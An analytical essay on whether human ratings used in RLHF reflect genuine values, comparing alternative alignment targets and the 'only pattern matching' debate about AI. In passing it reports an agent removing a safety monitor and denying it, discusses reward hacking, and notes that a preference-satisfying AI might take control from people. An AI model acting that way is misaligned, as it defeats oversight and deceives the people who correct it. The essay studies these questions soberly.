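Developers ask raters whether a chatbot should joke about a politician, or how harmful it would be to explain lock-picking, and treat the answers as a record of what people value. No proof or experiment can settle these questions, so researchers can't count the raters' mistakes as they can when people judge whether a program works. Each rater is the authority on her own values, but her rating may not reflect any value she holds. One sign of this is that she answers differently when asked again.

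### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the ten expected if everyone had flipped a coin. If each person either had a fixed view or flipped a coin, only six of the 20 would have had a view, and seven of the other 14 would have taken the same side twice by chance.

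Converse had good reason to suspect that some people were answering at random. The interviewers asked three times, and people's first answers predicted their third as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third better. On a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, the data fitted a model in which everyone either held a fixed view or answered at random. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

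Another political scientist, John Zaller, later suggested that people may have several conflicting concerns, such as wanting cheap housing and low taxes, and answer according to whichever comes to mind. Their answers would vary but still reflect things they care about.

### Preferences made on the spot

If people work out their answer only when someone asks, the way of asking can affect the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets such as these:

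- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95, and the long shot 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness can't explain the pattern.

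On average, the students priced safe bets 7 cents below their worth and long shots $3.56 above it. A student who made those errors on this pair would want $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot, yet would rather play the safe bet. If she were willing to trade at those prices, someone could sell her the long shot for $7.50, give her the safe bet in exchange for it, then buy the safe bet from her for $3.88 and keep $3.62.

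Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it down too little. When people choose between two bets, they don't have that starting point and pay more attention to the odds. In a version with real payoffs and careful instructions, 11 of 14 students still reversed at least once. The experimenters pressed them to reconsider, and nine changed an answer. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings.

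Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that someone forms while answering a question. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asks in what sense preferences exist at all if people rank the same options differently depending on how the question is asked.

Similarly, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases in which annotators' scores for individual chatbot answers conflicted with their choices when comparing them. Comparison drew their attention to differences, such as one answer sounding "a bit unnatural" beside the other.

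*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the choice-blindness experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9 per cent of the swaps. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, so some of them may have forgotten which one they chose, and some of their justifications still described the original choice. But people with firm views about which answer was better would presumably have noticed more often.

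### Two meanings of "helpful"

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his mother has dementia. One answer lists local services, and another mostly offers sympathy. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will pick the list, while one who takes it to mean supportive will pick the sympathy. If they see the same pair a month later, each will probably choose the same answer and pass the consistency check. The developer then records a difference in values, although the raters might agree completely about which answer is more informative and which is kinder.

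This is an example of measurement non-invariance, where the same question measures different things in different people. Developers need to distinguish it from a real difference in values. A system could adapt to each person if they want different things, but if they understand the question differently, the developer should rewrite it, perhaps by asking about accuracy and kindness separately. Interviewing raters about how they understood the question would help distinguish the two cases, as would looking for questions on which two groups diverge even though their other answers suggest similar views.

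### Testing the ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF makes three unstated assumptions about measurement: that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the truth when raters disagree. Other researchers have questioned the third assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues think the other two need checking first.

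They write a rater's response as r(x, c), where x is the item and c is the circumstances, such as the wording, order and timing. The rater's underlying preference, θ, can favour either answer or be empty. Developers usually see one response to each item, in one set of circumstances, so they can't tell whether the rater has a preference. They can get some idea by keeping x the same and varying c.

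The researchers tried this with PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical answers, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Example | One person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
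| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that merely repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

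These counts don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. The 25 non-attitudes are also weak evidence that people lack opinions about values, because all of them concerned factual questions or pleasantries such as greetings and thanks. This is partly because the researchers classified a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics. Someone who gives "Hi there!" a 10 and later a 100 probably doesn't care, and a reward model's uncertainty about greetings will do little harm.

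Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. This overstates the raters' inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 conflicts in the main comparison involved identical answers, and people can reasonably give different scores to different answers.

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of prompts that, in their view, made the same request in different words. People's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time.

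In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the reworded version referred to maximising the reactor's power output, which someone who knows little about reactors might take for ordinary engineering. That would be a factual mistake, and the person's opinion of nuclear accidents could still be stable.

### Who counts as inconsistent?

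According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. The inconsistent raters were more permissive, so removing them made the verdicts stricter. If those raters had no real opinion, averaging everyone's ratings would make AI systems more lenient than people with real opinions want.

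Both figures overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the difference in average score between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To study verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of these two changes, but removing the inconsistent raters changed 11 per cent of verdicts. Even that is probably higher than in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily.

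A more serious problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues defined inconsistency for this analysis. They did not count how often raters contradicted themselves. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But prompts on the same theme can vary greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose there are two themes, each with five prompts ranging from mild to severe. Anna gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 30 to every prompt about privacy. Ben reads each prompt carefully and scores the five prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Anna's ratio is 0, so she looks perfectly consistent. Ben's is about 1.1, so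 he looks as if he has no real preferences, although he is clearly the better rater.

This could also explain why the "inconsistent" raters were more permissive. People who give a high score to everything on an alarming theme tend to have both a high average and a low ratio. The result shows that a five-person panel's verdict can depend on who is on it, which developers should worry about, but it doesn't show that only the strict raters have real values. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

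Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same dataset as a sign of real differences in values, but their evidence is also limited. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, or 7 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Much of the remaining disagreement could come from values that nobody measured, different ideas of what "harmful" means, or chance.

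### Clear cases, weak preferences and new values

Many RLHF comparisons are between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences about those. Similarly, *Peering Through Preferences* found that scores and comparisons agreed when the answers were short and one was plainly wrong.

That is reassuring about a lot of training data, but close calls may matter more than one would expect. Wu trained two reward models on a public dataset after reversing 30 per cent of the labels. The smaller model changed its ranking of 40 per cent of test pairs when the reversed labels were on the closest calls, compared with 23 per cent when they were on the clearest cases. This test is harsher than real rating, since people who are unsure don't get every close call backwards.

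Another reply is that an unstable preference can still be a preference. Someone who picks answer A over answer B 75 per cent of the time prefers A weakly, and reward models can represent this. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. For this rater the difference is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and for someone who picks A 95 per cent of the time it is about 2.9.

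Research on bets supports this reply. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked people to make the same choices repeatedly and inferred how much each bet was worth to them. Most people's choices varied somewhat but fitted a coherent ranking, and the reversals largely disappeared. When the same people stated their prices directly, the reversals came back. Choices and prices were each fairly orderly, but they disagreed. A developer who always asks for comparisons may therefore get a coherent set of preferences, but still needs a reason to use that set rather than the one that scores would have produced.

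An overall figure of 75 per cent can also hide people with no preference. Every rater might choose A 75 per cent of the time, or half might always choose A while the others flip a coin. One rating per person can't distinguish these cases. If the developer asked everyone twice, 62.5 per cent would repeat their answer in the first case (0.75² + 0.25²) and 75 per cent in the second. The difference doesn't affect predictions of the average choice, but it matters a great deal for a system that adapts to individuals, because the coin-flippers have no preference for it to learn.

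Constructed values can also be real and important. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot should imitate a child's dead parent may form a view within a minute of being asked, and have good reasons for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that institutions deliberately cultivate values such as fairness and tolerance. Having to learn tolerance does not make it less valuable. But developers use ratings to predict what people would want in other situations, and a view that changes with the wording of the question is a poor basis for that prediction.

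### Which uses of ratings survive

Ratings are still useful for predicting what people will like in similar circumstances. A company can use them to learn which of two greetings its users will prefer, even if those users have no settled values about greetings. Ratings can also help a developer reject answers that nearly everyone finds plainly bad, however the question is worded. This criticism doesn't affect ratings of factual accuracy, where the problem is whether raters know enough.

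On contested questions, a single rating is weak evidence of what someone values. It is much better evidence if the person gives the same answer later and when the question is reworded, and if the developer has checked how the person understood the question. Without these checks, a high approval score shows only that the system pleases raters who see a particular wording, which is far too little to support a claim that the system is aligned, whatever it should be aligned to.

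Developers might also treat ratings like votes. Elections count the votes even of people who made up their minds in the polling booth, because a fair procedure gives the result its authority. Ratings could have authority for the same reason, but only if the developer chose the raters and worded the questions fairly. Hiring whoever is available and asking them once is not obviously fair.

Some of the checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. The repeats would help identify people who answer at random, though not those who consistently mean something unusual by "helpful". They also recommend letting raters say they can't judge. If many raters chose that option for the same question, the developer would have good reason to rewrite the question or leave it out of training.

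## If raw human judgement is not the target, what should be?

Because many ratings change with the wording or the day, several researchers want AI to have a more stable target. An AI could pursue the preferences behind people's flawed behaviour, the judgements they would reach under better conditions, the norms of the job it is doing, or standards such as accuracy that don't depend on anyone's preferences. The deflationary view raises problems for all of these targets, but much more serious ones for some than for others.

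### Working out what people want from what they do

Someone who keeps buying cigarettes and throwing them away probably wants to stop smoking. People often draw conclusions like this about one another, and an AI might learn to do the same. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and works out which goals would explain it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

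Now let −p be a planner that does with any set of wants what p would do with the opposite wants. If it starts from the opposite of R, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Both explanations predict the same moves, so watching more games won't show which is right. Strictly speaking, asking him won't either, because his answer is more behaviour to explain. If he says he wants to win, he may be telling the truth or hiding a plan to lose.

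Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't tell us what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Reversing both parts of an explanation adds almost nothing to that program, so simplicity can't distinguish the player who wants to win from the one who wants to lose. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts purely from habit. In another, he wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, so he never makes a mistake.

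A sensible explanation of human behaviour is probably longer, because it has to include which mistakes people make and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone working out what chocolate is really worth to those people would have to allow for details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and don't claim to have proved it.

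On the strong form of the deflationary view, the person with habits and no wants is close to a literal description of everybody, although the example is meant to be absurd. The moderate form allows that people have aims. A fire commander who imagines a plan going wrong and changes it must be comparing the imagined result with something he wants. But much of his behaviour comes from recognition, and it is hard to tell which parts of a habit serve his aims and which are mistakes.

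Suppose another chess player captures a piece whenever he can. This usually helps him win, but sometimes he falls into a trap. An observer could try to find out whether he cares about winning or about capturing pieces by watching positions where the two conflict. If he calculated, his moves in those positions would show which he cared about. But he captures only out of habit, so he takes the piece every time, and the observer concludes that he cares about capturing, even if losing upsets him a great deal.

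The resource-rational view offers a possible solution by treating people's biases as sensible short cuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. The view also assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Developers get an answer by adding assumptions. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose what they want more often than not. In its standard form,

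ln(odds of choosing A over B) = β × (value of A − value of B)

where β measures how reliably the person chooses what they want. For the earlier rater who picked A 75 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is about 1.1. If β is 1, A is worth 1.1 more to her than B. If β is −1, A is worth 1.1 less, and she is bad at getting what she wants. Her choices reveal only the product. Reward models settle the matter by taking β to be positive, which seems so obvious that hardly anyone would think to defend it.

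That assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A smoker who is trying to quit but gives in on nine evenings out of ten looks the same as one who happily smokes on nine evenings out of ten, and the formula gives smoking an advantage of about 2.2 for both. A developer can do better by allowing for particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate pleasures, and some researchers have inferred people's biases and preferences together. Other plausible assumptions are that people act more in line with their aims when they are rested and well informed, and that regret is evidence of a mistake.

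Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as acting well and nobody can deduce them from behaviour. They also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose a poker player with a very strong hand stays in against an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want his money, or to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she judged from her cards that she would win, and wants him to win if she judged from his confidence that she would lose. But a researcher looking inside her brain would have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented the opponent's manner. If she always stays in with a strong hand out of habit, she may not have estimated her chances at all.

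People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of them, which makes the problem less hard in practice than it looked in 2017. It will also have learned the disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that aims at the preferences behind people's behaviour therefore still relies on somebody's judgement about what counts as a mistake.

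### What people would want if they thought it through

Perhaps the target should be the judgements people would make under better conditions. In John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a person goes back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. In full-information theories, such as Peter Railton's, what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) extends this idea to everyone, so that an AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

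All of these allow a developer to admit that people's present judgements are poor. But the answer may depend on how the developer idealises those judgements, even when the correction is small. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out that people accept transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. People often break this rule when they have many options, which the paper attributes to losing track rather than to any considered wish. It describes a correction in which the developer asks about one pair at a time, fills in whatever follows by transitivity, and skips any pair that earlier answers have settled.

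A woman choosing a holiday might prefer the city to the coast, the coast to the mountains, and the mountains to the city. The developer needs to ask her only two questions.

| Questions asked | Preference filled in | Top choice |
|---|---|---|
| City or coast? Coast or mountains? | City over mountains | City |
| Coast or mountains? Mountains or city? | Coast over city | Coast |
| Mountains or city? City or coast? | Mountains over coast | Mountains |

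Each ranking is consistent, but the developer has determined her holiday by choosing which questions to ask. Real reflection is richer. If she saw all three of her answers, she might notice that her preferences go in a circle and think about what she wants from a holiday. But reflection also takes far more steps, so the order could matter at more points. The philosopher David Sobel raised a related doubt about full-information theories. A person would have to learn what many different lives are like and compare them fairly, but living one life may change how the next one seems.

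The deflationary view makes this problem worse. If people judge by learned patterns, extra time won't help much unless they also learn new ones, and somebody has to choose what they learn. A person would be better informed after ten years among economists or ten years in a monastery, but what they wanted would probably depend on which they had done.

A defender can reply that this matters only where the methods disagree. Almost any reasonable way of idealising people would leave them wanting enough to eat and not wanting to be tortured. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on this sort of agreement, and an AI could act on it while leaving other questions alone. That seems right, and it means idealised judgement can still be the target where the methods agree. But nobody can observe what an idealised person would say, so only actual people can check an AI's prediction of it.

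### The norms of a job

A pharmacist needs to supply the right drug, warn her customers about dangerous combinations and keep their illnesses private, but she doesn't need to know their deepest values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should likewise follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms.

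This target remains workable even if the deflationary view is right. People with no settled values about medicine can still agree that a pharmacist mustn't guess at a dose. Professions also write down many of their norms, teach them through examples and revise them after things go wrong, so no individual has to work them out alone. An AI can learn these norms from the same examples, and an inspector can often check whether it followed them.

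A target is harder to set for new roles, because no profession has long experience of imitating a dead parent for a grieving child, or of supervising thousands of copies of oneself. Even familiar norms may depend on human limits. A shopkeeper may remember what his regular customers buy, but a system that remembered everything about a billion customers would need different rules. People would have to negotiate those rules with little experience to draw on.

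Existing norms can also be bad. In some places, people consider an official helpful if he finds jobs for his relatives. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan worry that the negotiation will result in endorsing such practices if enough of the negotiators approve of them.

### Standards that don't depend on approval

Kazeev and Phan (2026) therefore argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that no preference should override certain standards. They think an AI should aim at competence, which means solving the user's problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers can check these standards without relying on people's approval. They can compare forecasts with events, and medical advice with patients' later health. To test honesty, they can compare the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities. By lawfulness, Kazeev and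 Phan mean predictable rules that apply to everyone alike, so the AI wouldn't help with a bribe even where bribes are normal. As long as it meets these standards, the AI should adapt to different cultures and values, for instance when giving advice about caring for elderly parents.

Competence is the goal and the others are constraints, so the AI can't trade honesty for better results. Without this rule, an AI rewarded for patients' health might learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits, because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan rule out that lie however much good it would do. The AI may still choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, and it can always decline to answer. They are fairly relaxed about persuasion, though, because they expect people to abandon an assistant that scolds them. Their AI would write a sales pitch but wouldn't invent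 a customer's testimonial.

Using outcomes as the target avoids much of the trouble with ratings. Whether a bridge stands up doesn't depend on whether its engineers' expertise is just pattern-following, and a fluent answer can win over a rater without improving the outcome. But this target helps only where someone can measure the outcome in time.

The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They warn that an AI aligned with local opinion would endorse it. But corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and there an accurate, honest and law-abiding AI could competently recommend it to a parent who wants immediate obedience. Kazeev and Phan let the user's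 goal determine what counts as success, and treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off between values. To rule out hitting children, they need to add that a child's welfare counts whatever the parent wants. Most people would probably accept that principle, but it doesn't come from any external measurement.

Some of their evidence that people's values are flawed is weak, too. They report that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone who hates corruption could easily agree with that.

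Rodemann and colleagues give statistical reasons for not training AI on observed behaviour. The people who volunteer as raters may differ from those who will use the system. Some raters skip sensitive questions, and others tend to agree with whatever they read or pick the first option. A larger sample of the same kind doesn't remove these biases. Talking to AI systems may also change what people prefer, so the preferences a developer is trying to match can shift. Rodemann and colleagues would rather start from explicit principles, because people are reasonably good at stating sensible rules but rather bad at following them. That fits Dawes's finding that people choose the right cues but combine them poorly.

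They illustrate their case with two methods of generating text from GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The first, DoubleExp, scored higher (87 to 83) on an automatic measure of how closely the text resembled human writing. The second, contrastive search, scored higher (90 to 82) on an automatic measure of coherence and variety, qualities the researchers had specified in advance. Human evaluators also preferred contrastive search, by 66 to 34 per cent for coherence and 59 to 41 per cent for fluency.

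The test was small and used an old model, and a measure of coherence unsurprisingly agreed with people judging coherence. The test does show that text can resemble human writing without being what people want to read. But Rodemann and colleagues decided which measure was better by asking people.

### Judgement moves but doesn't disappear

People play a similar part in every other target. They decide which behaviour counts as a mistake, what an idealised person should know, who takes part in negotiating a norm and which outcomes matter. They also have to interpret the chosen standard, for example by deciding when an omission becomes misleading. Under Kazeev and Phan's proposal, human judgement would still govern the AI, but through rules instead of ratings. They want developers to publish each version of their floor with reasons, so that researchers, regulators and the communities affected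 can challenge it.

Moving human judgement from individual ratings into written rules can improve it. A committee writing a rule about medical advice can spend months on it, consult doctors and publish a draft, while a rater may have a few minutes per answer. But a mistaken rule produces the same mistake everywhere, and a committee needs feedback as much as a rater does. The move therefore helps only if someone tracks the results and can change the rules.

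People may also have a right to decide even when they would decide badly. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would help her, and her surgeon's greater knowledge of medicine doesn't entitle him to operate anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI designed to satisfy someone's true preferences would have reason to take control away from that person whenever they were irrational. Most people would object to this even if the AI had worked out their preferences correctly, so their objection can't be only that the AI might be wrong.

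Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often supported discrimination. This is a good reason to limit majorities, but a weaker reason to take decisions away from people altogether, because the courts and constitutions that limit majorities are also human institutions.

The deflationary view strengthens the case for this right in one respect. If people form some of their values while deciding, an AI that decides for them prevents those values from forming, so its decision can't be a correct or incorrect prediction of them. The view may still seem to undermine the right, since it is hard to see why anyone should respect a choice that depended on the wording of a question.

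*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a case like this from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He finds neither option better, but they aren't equal either. If they were, a slightly greater chance of being useful in the war would make joining the better option, and it doesn't. An AI that scores the options with a weighted sum has to rank one above the other or call them equal, so Wang argues that it can't recognise the choice as hard. Wang treats large language models separately, since they can discuss a dilemma and say that it is hard. If neither option is better, more intelligence wouldn't reveal a better one. The student himself has to work out what to commit to, since it is his life.

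This argument is most convincing when the person deciding bears most of the consequences and can change course later. It does not give a power-station operator the right to ignore an alarm. It also requires the choice to be the person's own, which is doubtful if an AI has chosen the wording to produce a particular answer.

### A working compromise

None of these targets seems good enough alone, but each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Measurable outcomes suit factual questions, professional norms suit familiar work, and people can keep the decisions that are properly theirs. OpenAI has tried a similar combination in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values in the 29 October version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency,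 human agency, and care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms.

The target should be based on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and normally to treat people's instructions as the best evidence of that. The company sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

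*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the spec about cases where instructions and values seem to diverge. A model that only follows instructions literally, or seeks immediate approval, will fail in situations its users didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if he had already changed his mind because it predicts he would.

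This is a sensible use of idealised judgement, because a wrong prediction takes only a moment of the user's thought. It works less well when an AI agent spends hours on a task while the user is asleep. The agent may have to act on its best guess about what he would say, or stop and wait for him.

The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

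The document's legitimacy is open to question too. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that a core reason for having the Spec is the company's belief that more people should be able to understand and help shape AI. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new version, but it still writes the document and decides which objections to accept.

Training a model to follow the Spec also requires a person or another model to judge particular replies. Raters may disagree about whether warning the user about the angry email respected his choice or nagged him, much as they disagree about what "helpful" means.

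## Does "only pattern matching" count against an AI but not against us?

Suppose a model trained on a document like the Model Spec gives honest, considerate replies in test after test. A sceptic can still say it only imitates the good behaviour of the people it learned from. In an article in Nautilus, the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares chatbots to a bathroom mirror. The face in the mirror has no warmth or depth, and on this view a reflection of a mind isn't a mind either.

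Writing in *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the concern that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They call for tests to find out whether a model is only imitating, whereas people who dismiss AI as "only pattern matching" assume that it is.

The dismissal also assumes that conduct produced by learned patterns can't really be good. That assumption is awkward because much human expertise consists of learned patterns, and moral conduct may too. Children learn to say thank you long before they understand gratitude, and adults who return a dropped wallet seldom reason about property rights first. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. The parity reply is that if learned imitation rules out good conduct in the model, it also rules it out in most people.

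Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, apply this reply to the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" (a token is a word or part of one). They suggest that, by the same reasoning, people are "just next-child producers", because evolution favoured whatever left more descendants. Their point is that a simple training goal can produce a complicated system. They also note that people often rely on memory in tasks that seem to test reasoning. But they don't argue that models think, and they accept that the world in which people evolved may have been richer than online text.

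### Measuring machines against an inflated picture of people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, traces some unfair comparisons to "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people perform. The idea comes from research on animals, where some experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. Someone who assumes that human abilities don't depend on such support will easily overlook the difference.

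Buckner's example closest to alignment is reward hacking. Critics say that AI systems trained by reward exploit the reward instead of learning real solutions. Buckner replies that people do this too. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* found that they could gain a little experience by building and dismantling copper statues, and some did so for twelve hours straight. Nobody concludes that these players can't learn or have misunderstood the game, but the designers do need to fix the rewards.

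This is a good answer to someone who thinks reward hacking proves a lack of intelligence, but it shouldn't reassure someone worried about safety. If clever people exploit a badly designed score, we should expect clever machines to do the same. Buckner wants fair comparisons, but he allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of AI systems than of people.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a related mistake about methods rather than results. They call it mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution can't be general, however well it performs. If a model has learned a general method of addition that differs somewhat from the one people use, that difference is no reason to deny that the model can add.

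A 2024 preprint contrasts a model that adds by a general method with one that relies on a table of memorised sums. A table with a million entries could cover every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. It would get full marks on any test within that range and fail on the first sum outside it. An examiner therefore needs to set sums outside that range to tell the table from the general method, and it doesn't matter whether either resembles human arithmetic.

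If the same holds for conduct, a model needs a way of being honest that carries over to new cases to be reliably honest, but it doesn't need to feel guilt or reason as a conscientious person would. The comparison is imperfect because many new moral situations have no agreed answer, whereas every new sum does.

Millière and Rathkopf also complain that researchers distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they actually do) when people fail a test, but tend to forget the distinction when a model fails. They cite a network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered. The distinction matters for understanding the network, but less for an alignment claim, which is about how a system reliably acts. If another habit often overrides a model's tendency to be honest, that tendency isn't enough to show that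 the model is aligned.

### Two ways to debunk a machine mind

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two general strategies for showing that language models don't have minds. They use "deflationism" to mean doubts about machine minds, which is different from the deflationary view that human reasoning is mostly pattern matching. Anyone who holds that view of humans has less reason to deny that a pattern-matching machine can reason.

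The robustness strategy starts from failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor will suspect that she has memorised the answers or cheated. Similarly, if a model passes a test but fails when someone changes a detail, the sceptic concludes that it probably never had the ability.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good reasoning, but they think it is harder to apply than it looks, because a failure may have a cause other than poor reasoning, such as a limit on what the model can perceive. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters.

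People also make strange mistakes, and we still credit them with minds. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't there. Many also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Some models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". They still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother when the riddle was changed to say that his mother had died.

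It is also hard to say how new a test must be to rule out memorisation. Changing the characters' names is probably not enough, but nobody has a principled threshold. People also do better on familiar versions of a problem. It is also unclear how closely a model has to resemble people to count as having beliefs. Evidence against our beliefs tends to make us uncomfortable, but a system that felt no discomfort might still have beliefs.

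These replies work well against someone who infers from a few odd failures that a model has no mind, but they give much less support to a claim that a model is aligned. If a model tells the truth to polite users and lies to rude ones, its developer has a serious problem, whether or not the model really understands honesty.

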